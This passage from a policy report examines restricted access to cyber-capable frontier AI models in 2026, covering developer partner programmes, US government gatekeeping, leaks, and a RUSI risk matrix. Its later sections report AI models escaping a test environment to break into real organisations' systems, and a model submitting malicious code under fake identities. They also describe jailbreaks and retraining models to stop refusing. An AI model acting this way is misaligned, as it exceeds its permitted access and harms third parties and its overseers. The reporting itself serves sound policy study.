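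Five months later the ledger showed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, only 15 more fixes than in September. These totals make the fix rate look too low, because most of the findings are candidates that nobody has checked. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 5,276 findings are left in the public ledger after duplicates and withdrawn reports are removed, and that maintainers had received all but 193 of them. The 217 fixes are about 4% of what maintainers received. The true share is probably higher, since Garrity found twice as many published vulnerabilities as the ledger has fixes. The ledger also seems to cover only Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, so it does not show how many of the partners' 129,000 discovered flaws remain unfixed.

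The quality of the reports is also in dispute. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 from Anthropic. By early November he had assessed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of the findings it has reviewed are real. Both figures may be accurate, because curl is only one project and Anthropic now sends many reports unchecked to maintainers who ask for them. But every false report takes up time that a maintainer could have spent fixing a real flaw.

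OpenAI's experience suggests that sending a patch with the report helps. Its open-source effort pairs models with reviewers from the security firm Trail of Bits, who check the findings and test repairs before a maintainer sees them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 858 issues in 41 projects, 263 patches, and 143 patches that maintainers accepted. That is one accepted patch for every six issues, a far better rate than the ledger's, although OpenAI's effort is much smaller and the two companies count differently.

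As for the third premise, a repair to Firefox protects anyone who installs the update, while a repair to a bank's private code protects the bank and its customers but not a smaller bank with different software. Even public fixes spread slowly. Anthropic acknowledged in May that users often take a long time to install patches, and that models like Mythos make this delay more dangerous by making flaws quicker and cheaper to exploit. A joint industry report, which CyberScoop covered in June, predicted that attackers with AI would outpace patching in the near term.

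Anthropic's own plans cast doubt on the idea that a few recipients can protect the rest. When it had around 200 partners, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It also started a programme that sends engineers to operators of power, water and transport systems, which suggests that the fixes were not reaching those operators without help.

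The argument is strongest for recipients that own widely used code, employ people to repair it and can send updates directly to their users. Open-source projects are short of people's time. Anthropic's newer support for them, a $35 million fund announced in August, consists of credits for using Claude, which will help only if the model can take over checking and patching flaws as well as finding them.

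### Who gains an advantage

Model access that a company's rivals cannot buy is worth money, whatever the developer's motive for granting it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. By August, even admission to the lower-level Cyber Verification Program was news, with Lagonsin's *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (2026) reporting one security vendor's acceptance.

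The objection applies most clearly to companies that sell security. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were in Glasswing from the first day and are also among OpenAI's partners. A competitor outside both programmes had to use public models. In the spring these were weaker than the models the partners had, and the strong one that came later refused much of the work that security companies do. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says its public models block "most cyber work".

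Small firms also find the entry conditions harder to meet, because background checks, managed devices and certified testers cost a company of ten people proportionally far more than they cost Accenture. Independent testers cannot apply for the higher tier of either programme, even if offensive testing is their whole business. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service cannot yet join Anthropic's programme there, because Bedrock does not support the human review that the programme normally requires.

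Companies outside the United States have had to wait longer. All 11 launch partners that Anthropic named are American, and GPT-Rosalind was available only in the United States at first. Glasswing's June expansion reached more than 15 countries, but when Mythos 5 returned after its suspension, it went to American organisations.

The developers also compete in the security market. Anthropic decides which security vendors may use Mythos, and its own Claude Security product has run on Mythos 5 since August. OpenAI sells Codex Security and vets companies that may sell competing products. A rejected vendor may wonder whether competition influenced the decision, even if the developer acted in good faith.

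Defenders of the programmes can argue that some companies had to get access first, and that Anthropic chose partners by how many people an attack on them would harm. A flaw in Microsoft's code endangers more people than one in a start-up's, so an honest effort at defence would produce a list of large companies. This is a good argument for including companies that maintain important software. It is less convincing for companies that mainly sell security products, because their access benefits their own customers but not their rivals' customers.

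Both companies also subsidise organisations that could not otherwise afford the models. OpenAI has offered $1 billion of Daybreak access over six months to local governments, community banks, non-profits, operators of critical infrastructure and open-source maintainers. This helps small organisations defend themselves, but the offer does not clearly extend to small security vendors that compete with CrowdStrike.

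The most persuasive reply is that the advantage was temporary. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos in April, and about 200 had it in June. Since October, an independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription has been able to apply for it. Anyone can now use the closely related Fable models for other work. The lead that mattered most therefore lasted about six months. Some of the advantage persists. Anthropic says that most operators of critical infrastructure do not need the Specialized tier and that running such infrastructure does not qualify them for it, yet it moved existing Glasswing members to that tier as a group.

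The evidence that selected firms have profited is mostly indirect. Lobbying and publicity show that companies expect access to be valuable, but not that any company has lost a contract for lack of it. It is clearer that the developers decide who gets access, a power they profess to dislike. CyberScoop quoted OpenAI's view that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", yet OpenAI reviews each request for Daybreak, and approval is not automatic. Published criteria, like those Anthropic now has, at least let rejected applicants see what was missing and apply again, in Anthropic's case after seven days. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be best placed to run large security projects of this kind, but eight months later the companies still handle admissions themselves.

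## Governments as recipients and as gatekeepers

Since June 2026, however, the US government has influenced who may use the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It tests those models and buys them too. A government can therefore have three roles:

| Role | What the government does | Access it has |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Looks for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Often an unreleased version, sometimes with safeguards reduced or removed |
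| Customer | Uses the model for its own work, including defence and intelligence | A working product, sometimes on classified networks or special terms |
| Gatekeeper | Decides, or helps to decide, who else may use the model | Possibly none |

Suppose a developer reports three government recipients: a testing institute that uses a helpful-only checkpoint to check the developer's safety claims, an army that pays to run the model on a classified network, and a ministry that tries the model before ruling on which companies may have it. A reader who sees only "government: 3" cannot tell how much testing took place or who decides which companies get access. The entry would also leave out an office that approves customers but has no access to the model itself.

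One agency can be the gatekeeper, tester and potential user of the same model. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough for special treatment. The NSA also helps to run the tests behind that decision. As an intelligence agency, it breaks into foreign computer systems, and a model that finds software flaws would help it do so. The order makes the government's early access subject to "use" requirements but does not specify them, so outsiders cannot tell whether an agency that receives a model for testing may use it for anything else.

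A government customer that buys only the ordinary product is not a recipient of specialised access. The June order directs officials to help agencies, local authorities and critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cybersecurity tools, including the strongest models where appropriate.

Large customers can also put pressure on a developer. According to RUSI, Anthropic and the Department of Defense had a dispute over the use of Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The dispute was about terms of sale, but it was still going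 on when other officials began to restrict Anthropic's models, and some critics doubt that the dispute and the restrictions were separate.

### What the testing institutes receive

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

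The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by May, some of models that were still unreleased. Since CAISI can evaluate one model several times, it may have tested fewer than 40 models. Developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies may take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so testers can use secret knowledge, for example about weapons, that they could not share with a company or a university, but the public then has to accept their conclusions without seeing the evidence.

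Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models. Developers have reported British tests of at least four Claude models and of GPT-5's safeguards, but these are only the cases they chose to mention. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the UK institute, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It says none of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests.

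Both institutes depend on the developers' consent, whereas the European Union's AI Office has legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. Developers may show more to testers that have no power to punish them.

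CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which took two of Anthropic's models offline in June. That action followed a report by researchers at Amazon, and there is no sign that CAISI's tests prompted it. But a company that gives CAISI a model without safeguards now has to consider what else the department might do with the results.

### The June order

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The NSA's director would use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose those partners together, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

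Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order puts the 30-day review before release to the partners, though news reports often described it as a review before public release. After the review, only the partners and perhaps the government have the model, and the order sets no limit on how long this second period lasts. In principle, a developer and the government could agree never to release a model to the public.

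The order also ruled out using this part to require any licence or permit for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the ban as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

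The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed the concern was that users could get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without such a workaround. It also argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

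Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, but others agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that he said he had found no risk beyond those in other public models, including Chinese ones. The government may have had classified evidence that neither Stamos nor Anthropic had seen, but on the public evidence its response was out of proportion to the flaw.

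### Two limited releases on 26 June

Two weeks after the directive, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the number at around 100. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Fortune (2026). For a few days, the selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable 5, which Anthropic had built for the public. This makes sense if the government wanted to control who had access to the models' capabilities, since it could vet 100 organisations but not Fable's millions of users.

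On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers instead of holding the general launch it had planned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". ABC News reported that the administration had approved the 20 customers, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI did not name the customers at the time. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* adds that approved organisations could also get versions with relaxed safeguards.

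OpenAI complied with the arrangement but said that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limits because it thought they were the best route to a broad release within weeks, and it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. OpenAI therefore objected to government control over who could use a finished model, but was still willing to show its models to officials first.

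The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department kept the right to reinstate the licensing requirement. These terms went well beyond repairing one flaw in Fable 5 and gave the government a continuing role in Anthropic's launches. OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days, until the general release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

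### Who chooses the trusted partners

On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of Glasswing and Daybreak themselves. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that both partner lists now needed government approval, and linked the change to a programme called Gold Eagle.

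The White House denied CNBC's claim. An official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases, and the administration maintained that participation was voluntary. But when the controls on Fable 5 ended, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The denial is also narrower than CNBC's claim, because a government could leave the release date to the company and still choose who gets the model first.

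The evidence that the US government selected recipients is strongest for late June, when the Commerce Department authorised a set of organisations by letter and OpenAI acknowledged a request from the government. Since then, public evidence has come mainly from anonymous sources. One visible sign of government involvement is that Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Anthropic's highest cybersecurity tier.

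The administration finished its framework by the deadline of 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had read it or when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, according to Politico reporting cited by Fortune (2026). Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic at a White House meeting on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the next day that the plan would exempt cheaper open models.

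The order doesn't define a trusted partner, so companies that want to become one have little guidance. The Information reported confusion about the programme and said membership might be one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". Just Security cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which noted the lack of criteria and urged companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of selection. This advice is sensible for clients, but it favours companies that can afford lobbyists.

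### Britain waits its turn

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. The Next Web's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico and Bloomberg, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic appears to have complied by offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, though it said it was working with the government to extend access to others in the United States and abroad.

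The official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". But the UK institute was testing Fable 5's safeguards alongside the US government in the weeks before the model's launch. Either the policy came later, or American testers had gone first.

If the delay is short, Britain loses little more than time. With a longer delay, the institute might see a model only after launch, too late for its findings to affect the decision to release it. Other countries would lose too, because a second government with its own methods may find weaknesses that the first one missed.

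The framework was still secret in mid-October. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* noted that outsiders could not establish, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

By early December the strongest general models, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were on sale to the public, so the June restrictions had not become a permanent ban on broad releases. The government's remaining influence is over the period before launch and over models with fewer safeguards, such as the Mythos series.

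### The security case for state selection

A careless or dishonest early user of a powerful hacking model can harm people who have no dealings with the developer or its customers, such as the staff and patients of a hospital. Private contracts do not protect the hospital, so there is a case for public authorities to help decide who gets access.

Governments also know things that developers do not. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has broken into an applicant's network, or that a water company is more exposed than its size suggests. It can also use the head start to repair the government's own systems, and the official gave this as the reason for making Britain wait.

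Developers also have commercial interests in who gets access. An OpenAI executive, discussing mandatory evaluations, told Politico that "we don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally". Events over the summer added to the case for oversight. Forlini (2026) noted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models hacked into the company Hugging Face, and that Anthropic then reported three break-ins by its own models.

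These are good reasons for a government to test models before launch and to warn developers about particular recipients. They are weaker reasons for it to choose every recipient, because an agency with secret information about one applicant can veto that applicant without drawing up a list of 20 approved customers. The case for a government-chosen list is also weaker if attackers have similar tools from other sources. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, June 2026) cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If those evaluations were right, keeping American models from most defenders did little to stop a determined attacker.

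David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting American models abandoned the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. Others in the industry wanted the government involved but asked for settled rules. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

### Legal basis

The administration's measures have different legal foundations. The directive to Anthropic was legally binding under export-control law. The limits on GPT-5.6 were a request. The framework is formally voluntary, and Just Security argues that it had to be, because the order invokes no specific statute and courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme without one.

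Critics reply that the command made the requests hard to refuse. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced a rival's products offline. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had already described the export controls as effectively a licensing regime that could spread to other developers.

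The timing makes pressure plausible, but companies have other reasons to cooperate. RUSI observes that a developer on good terms with the security establishment may win government contracts, and that trusted-partner status is commercially valuable. Just Security suggests that leading developers may prefer informal deals to legislation because they have influence over such deals that smaller rivals lack. Whatever its reasons, a company that accepts a "voluntary" limit has no order to challenge in court, and customers who lose access have even weaker grounds for a challenge.

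### Favouritism

In May the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg Government, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). Any company or government that selects early users picks winners to some extent. When a government selects them, there is the further worry that officials could reward political friends.

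The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president holding back one developer's model while releasing one from a competitor his family has invested in. Critics have not documented a real case of this kind. The Center concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way, but it is suspicious of this one because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the administration's record of punishing opponents.

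Outsiders cannot check whether the suspicion is fair, because OpenAI did not identify its first 20 customers and the government has published neither the reasons for its choices nor a way to appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quoted.

### Secrecy

There are sound reasons to keep the test questions secret. A published benchmark of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. One start-up founder warned Axios that AI companies might try to "game" such tests. These risks do not explain why the procedure, the deadlines, the criteria for partners or the route of appeal should also be secret.

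Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called hiding the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach", citing both the directive to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received, so the companies best placed to comply had also helped to edit the rules.

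CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, more than a month after officials finished it.

### Foreign users

The June directive was based only on nationality, so it treated a British hospital and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic the same way as a hostile intelligence service. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the administration was withholding the most powerful models from allies and criticising Europe for its weak AI industry.

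A government may reasonably protect its own systems first. But allied countries run many of the same products as American companies, and criminals can attack an unpatched system abroad and use it to reach systems in the United States. Delaying allied defenders therefore also delays some repairs that Americans rely on.

Government gatekeeping also gives other countries a reason to seek alternatives to US models. RUSI argues that the cut-off showed foreign users that the US government could end their access to a model overnight. It expects more spending on national models and more use of open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Some of this would have happened anyway, since countries also favour local or open models for reasons of cost and national pride. RUSI doubts that many countries can become fully independent.

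A government can publish the terms on which it claims access to models, as the EU has done for its AI Office. The American framework instead uses a classified threshold, so developers abroad cannot know whether their models would cross it.

### Bills in Congress

Legislation could supply the missing legal basis. While complying with the June directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

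As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, the kind of licence the June order disclaimed. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

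Evaluators with a legal right to be inside a company would not need an invitation, and the company could not exclude them after an unwelcome report. But staff who volunteer a worrying result to CAISI today might withhold it from an evaluator whose department can block the product. A law could reduce this problem by requiring companies to hand over specified test results, and by separating the officials who test models from those who decide whether they can be released.

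Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until the middle of 2028. Until then, informal arrangements would still govern most of what the Act covers. Approving a model's release would also not settle who may use the model before it is released. A law that let officials block a dangerous model but did not address trusted partners would therefore not change who chooses the early recipients.

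## Leaks, theft and misuse, and how they are limited

Each new recipient of a restricted model adds another place from which the model can leak and more people who could misuse it, regardless of who chooses the recipients. The developer's total risk depends on how many recipients there are, what each one holds and how well each one guards it.

The worst that can happen after a theft depends on the kind of access the recipient had. A thief with a stolen password for a black-box service can use the model until the developer notices and closes the account. Copying the weights lets a thief keep the model permanently and retrain it to stop refusing requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites research in which Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was retrained this way for under $200 of computing. Stolen access to a helpful-only model behind an API falls between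 these two cases, because the developer can still cut the thief off, but until then the model will answer nearly anything.

### The arithmetic of many recipients

Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of a breach in any year, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* recipients has a breach that year is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one breach | Average number of breaches a year | Chance of at least one if half the risk is shared |
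|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.05 | 3.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.5 | 22.6% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 2 | 63.5% |

A leak risk that looks negligible for one careful company can make a leak likely somewhere in a large programme. Project Glasswing had about 50 members in April 2026 and about 200 in June. As an illustration, if each member independently had a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one would be about 40% with 50 members and 87% with 200.

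Independence is a poor assumption, mainly because recipients use the same suppliers. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported on an attack that involved more than 2,500 organisations and a single compromised software package, LiteLLM. The last column of the table allows for shared suppliers by supposing that half of each recipient's risk comes from one supplier that they all use, with a 0.5% yearly chance of a breach that exposes every recipient. All the recipients would then lose their access details together about once in 200 years. The independent calculation therefore overstates the chance of at least one breach and understates how bad the worst year could be. The average number of breaches hardly changes, because averages add up in the same way whether or not the events are linked.

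Recipients also differ in how careful they are. If four have a 1% risk of a breach and a fifth has a 20% risk, the chance of at least one breach is 23%, about the same as for 26 recipients with a 1% risk each. A developer with a short list may therefore reduce its risk more by improving or removing the least careful recipient than by refusing new ones.

None of these figures measures harm. The expected yearly damage is the sum of *pᵢ* × *dᵢ* over all recipients, where *pᵢ* is the chance that recipient *i* has a breach in a given year and *dᵢ* is the damage the breach would do, so one recipient with a copy of the weights can add more to this total than a hundred with monitored accounts.

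### Restricted models that outsiders have reached

Meta lost control of a model's weights in this way in 2023. That February it distributed LLaMA, a model still in development, to approved outside researchers. Hurel and colleagues recount that the full model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. They class this as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors and weak protection. Meta did not intend to publish the model, but someone probably also breached its trust deliberately, because it is hard to upload a model to a file-sharing network by accident.

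Claude Mythos Preview was supposed to be much harder to reach, because Anthropic kept the weights and admitted only selected organisations. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had used the model since the day it was announced. One of them was an Anthropic contractor. The group also used information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up involved in AI training. According to Bloomberg, the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but it still had access when the story appeared two weeks after the announcement.

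Anthropic confirmed only part of this. Free Malaysia Today's *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the company was investigating, and Anthropic told Bloomberg that the suspected route was an outside vendor's environment. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* added that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The news site VKTR said Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. Public reports describe unauthorised use of a service and give no sign that anyone copied the weights.

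David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people had access through the companies Anthropic had admitted, and said that each additional person made a leak more likely. His reasoning about numbers is sound, and it suggests counting people as well as organisations. But the unauthorised users reportedly got in through a supplier, not a company on Anthropic's list, so a shorter list would not have closed that route. Lindner also said that if a random online forum could breach the model, China must already have done so, but this was a guess for which he offered no evidence.

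The breach at Mercor also contributed to the one at Anthropic's vendor, which is another reason not to treat such events as independent. An attacker can combine data leaked from one company with a contractor's legitimate access at another.

Developers sometimes end a recipient's access before anything leaks. Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that Anthropic revoked a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos after US officials became concerned. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* identified the company as SK Telecom, a Glasswing partner that denied having connections to China. Neither article reports that SK Telecom leaked anything.

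In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had reached the internet from the test environment of Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities. CFO Dive reported that Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar event. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar dated the earliest incident to April and called for hearings and a full investigation into the company's culpability.

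Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at all three developers involved one outside tester. Each developer could have seen that tester as a single recipient posing a modest risk, but it was a common point of failure for the industry, much like the shared supplier in the table.

Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that during a July evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software.

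### The RUSI taskforce's ratings

Before most of these incidents became public, Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access create which risks. Their study for RUSI, published in May 2026, draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on individual consultations. The 39 experts who contributed included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists, policy experts and AI company staff. Taskforce members and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

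Google supported the project, although the paper says its views are not necessarily Google's. Google decides how much access to give to its own models, so it has an interest in how people describe the risks. Even so, the paper argues against blanket restrictions and treats better security as a way to make deeper testing possible, so it does not simply favour developers.

The study defines seven categories of risk and lists controls to match them:

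| Risk | What happens | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers | Secure environments that files cannot leave, session logs, a duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one | An API that permits only the agreed task, checks for suspicious patterns of requests |
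| Model manipulation | Someone with deep access changes the model, for example by planting hidden behaviour | No separate entry |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone tricks an unchanged model into ignoring its safeguards | Time-limited testing, isolated fine-tuning, agreed ways to report weaknesses |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals the model or sensitive information about it | Tools that detect escaping data, staff training, a duty to report incidents |
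| Credential compromise | Someone obtains a recipient's log-in details | Physical security keys, monitoring for unusual activity, a security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the agreed period, and someone exploits it | Automatic expiry, departure checklists, searches for dormant accounts |

The study treats *weaponisation*, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other risks. Its controls against weaponisation include vetting evaluators and requiring them to report dangerous abilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours.

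The experts then rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk. The paper's summary counts six types, its main text lists seven, and the final matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. These are the combinations that it rates "high":

| Type of access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading answers | Jailbreak |
| Viewing the model's internals, including weights | Model theft, accidental exposure |
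| Changing the model's internals | Model manipulation, jailbreak, weaponisation, access persistence |
| Configuration, such as the system prompt | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and connected systems | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence |

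The ability to change a model's internals stands out, with four high ratings. A hidden change to the model can affect everyone who later uses it, whereas a jailbreak lasts only for a session.

Accidental exposure and access persistence each get three high ratings, more than any other risk. Both can start with a simple mistake, such as an evaluator saving confidential results in an unprotected folder or a developer forgetting to close an account. According to the study, a contractor for Anthropic left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone, although there was no evidence of misuse.

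A "high" rating means that the access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. The rating does not measure damage, so jailbreaking through ordinary requests and stealing the weights through access to the internals are both rated "high", even though stealing the weights would usually cause far more lasting harm. The ratings help show where an attacker might start, but a developer would have to estimate the damage separately before using them to calculate expected harm.

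The ratings are expert judgements, supported by published research and known incidents where these exist. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their examples come from elsewhere in the technology industry, so they show that an attack is possible but not how often it happens to evaluators. They conclude that ordinary requests and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk, but configuration is the only type of access without a high rating in their matrix.

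The study covered only closed models, and only access for evaluation companies and independent researchers. It excluded government regulators and law enforcement, which may have better security but are also more attractive targets for foreign spies. It focused on human attackers and human error. It mentioned misbehaviour by the model as another danger but mostly left it aside, so its ratings are of little use for judging incidents like those at Irregular.

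### What the controls can stop

The study assigns every technical control to the developer, splits most of the procedures and contract terms between developer and evaluator, and leaves nothing to the evaluator alone. This division makes sense because the developer can build expiry dates and limits into its API once for everyone, while each evaluator has to protect its own devices and screen its own staff.

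Automatic expiry is cheap and can greatly reduce the risk of a breach. In the earlier example of 200 recipients with independent 1% yearly risks, the chance of at least one breach falls from 86.6% to 15.4% if each recipient has access for only one month of the year and the risk is spread evenly over time. This works only if the account is actually closed. Expiry also doesn't protect weights that a recipient has already copied, so the study recommends environments that prevent copying.

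OpenAI has applied some of these principles to its cybersecurity models. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber that combined the most permissive behaviour with stronger identity checks and controls on each account.

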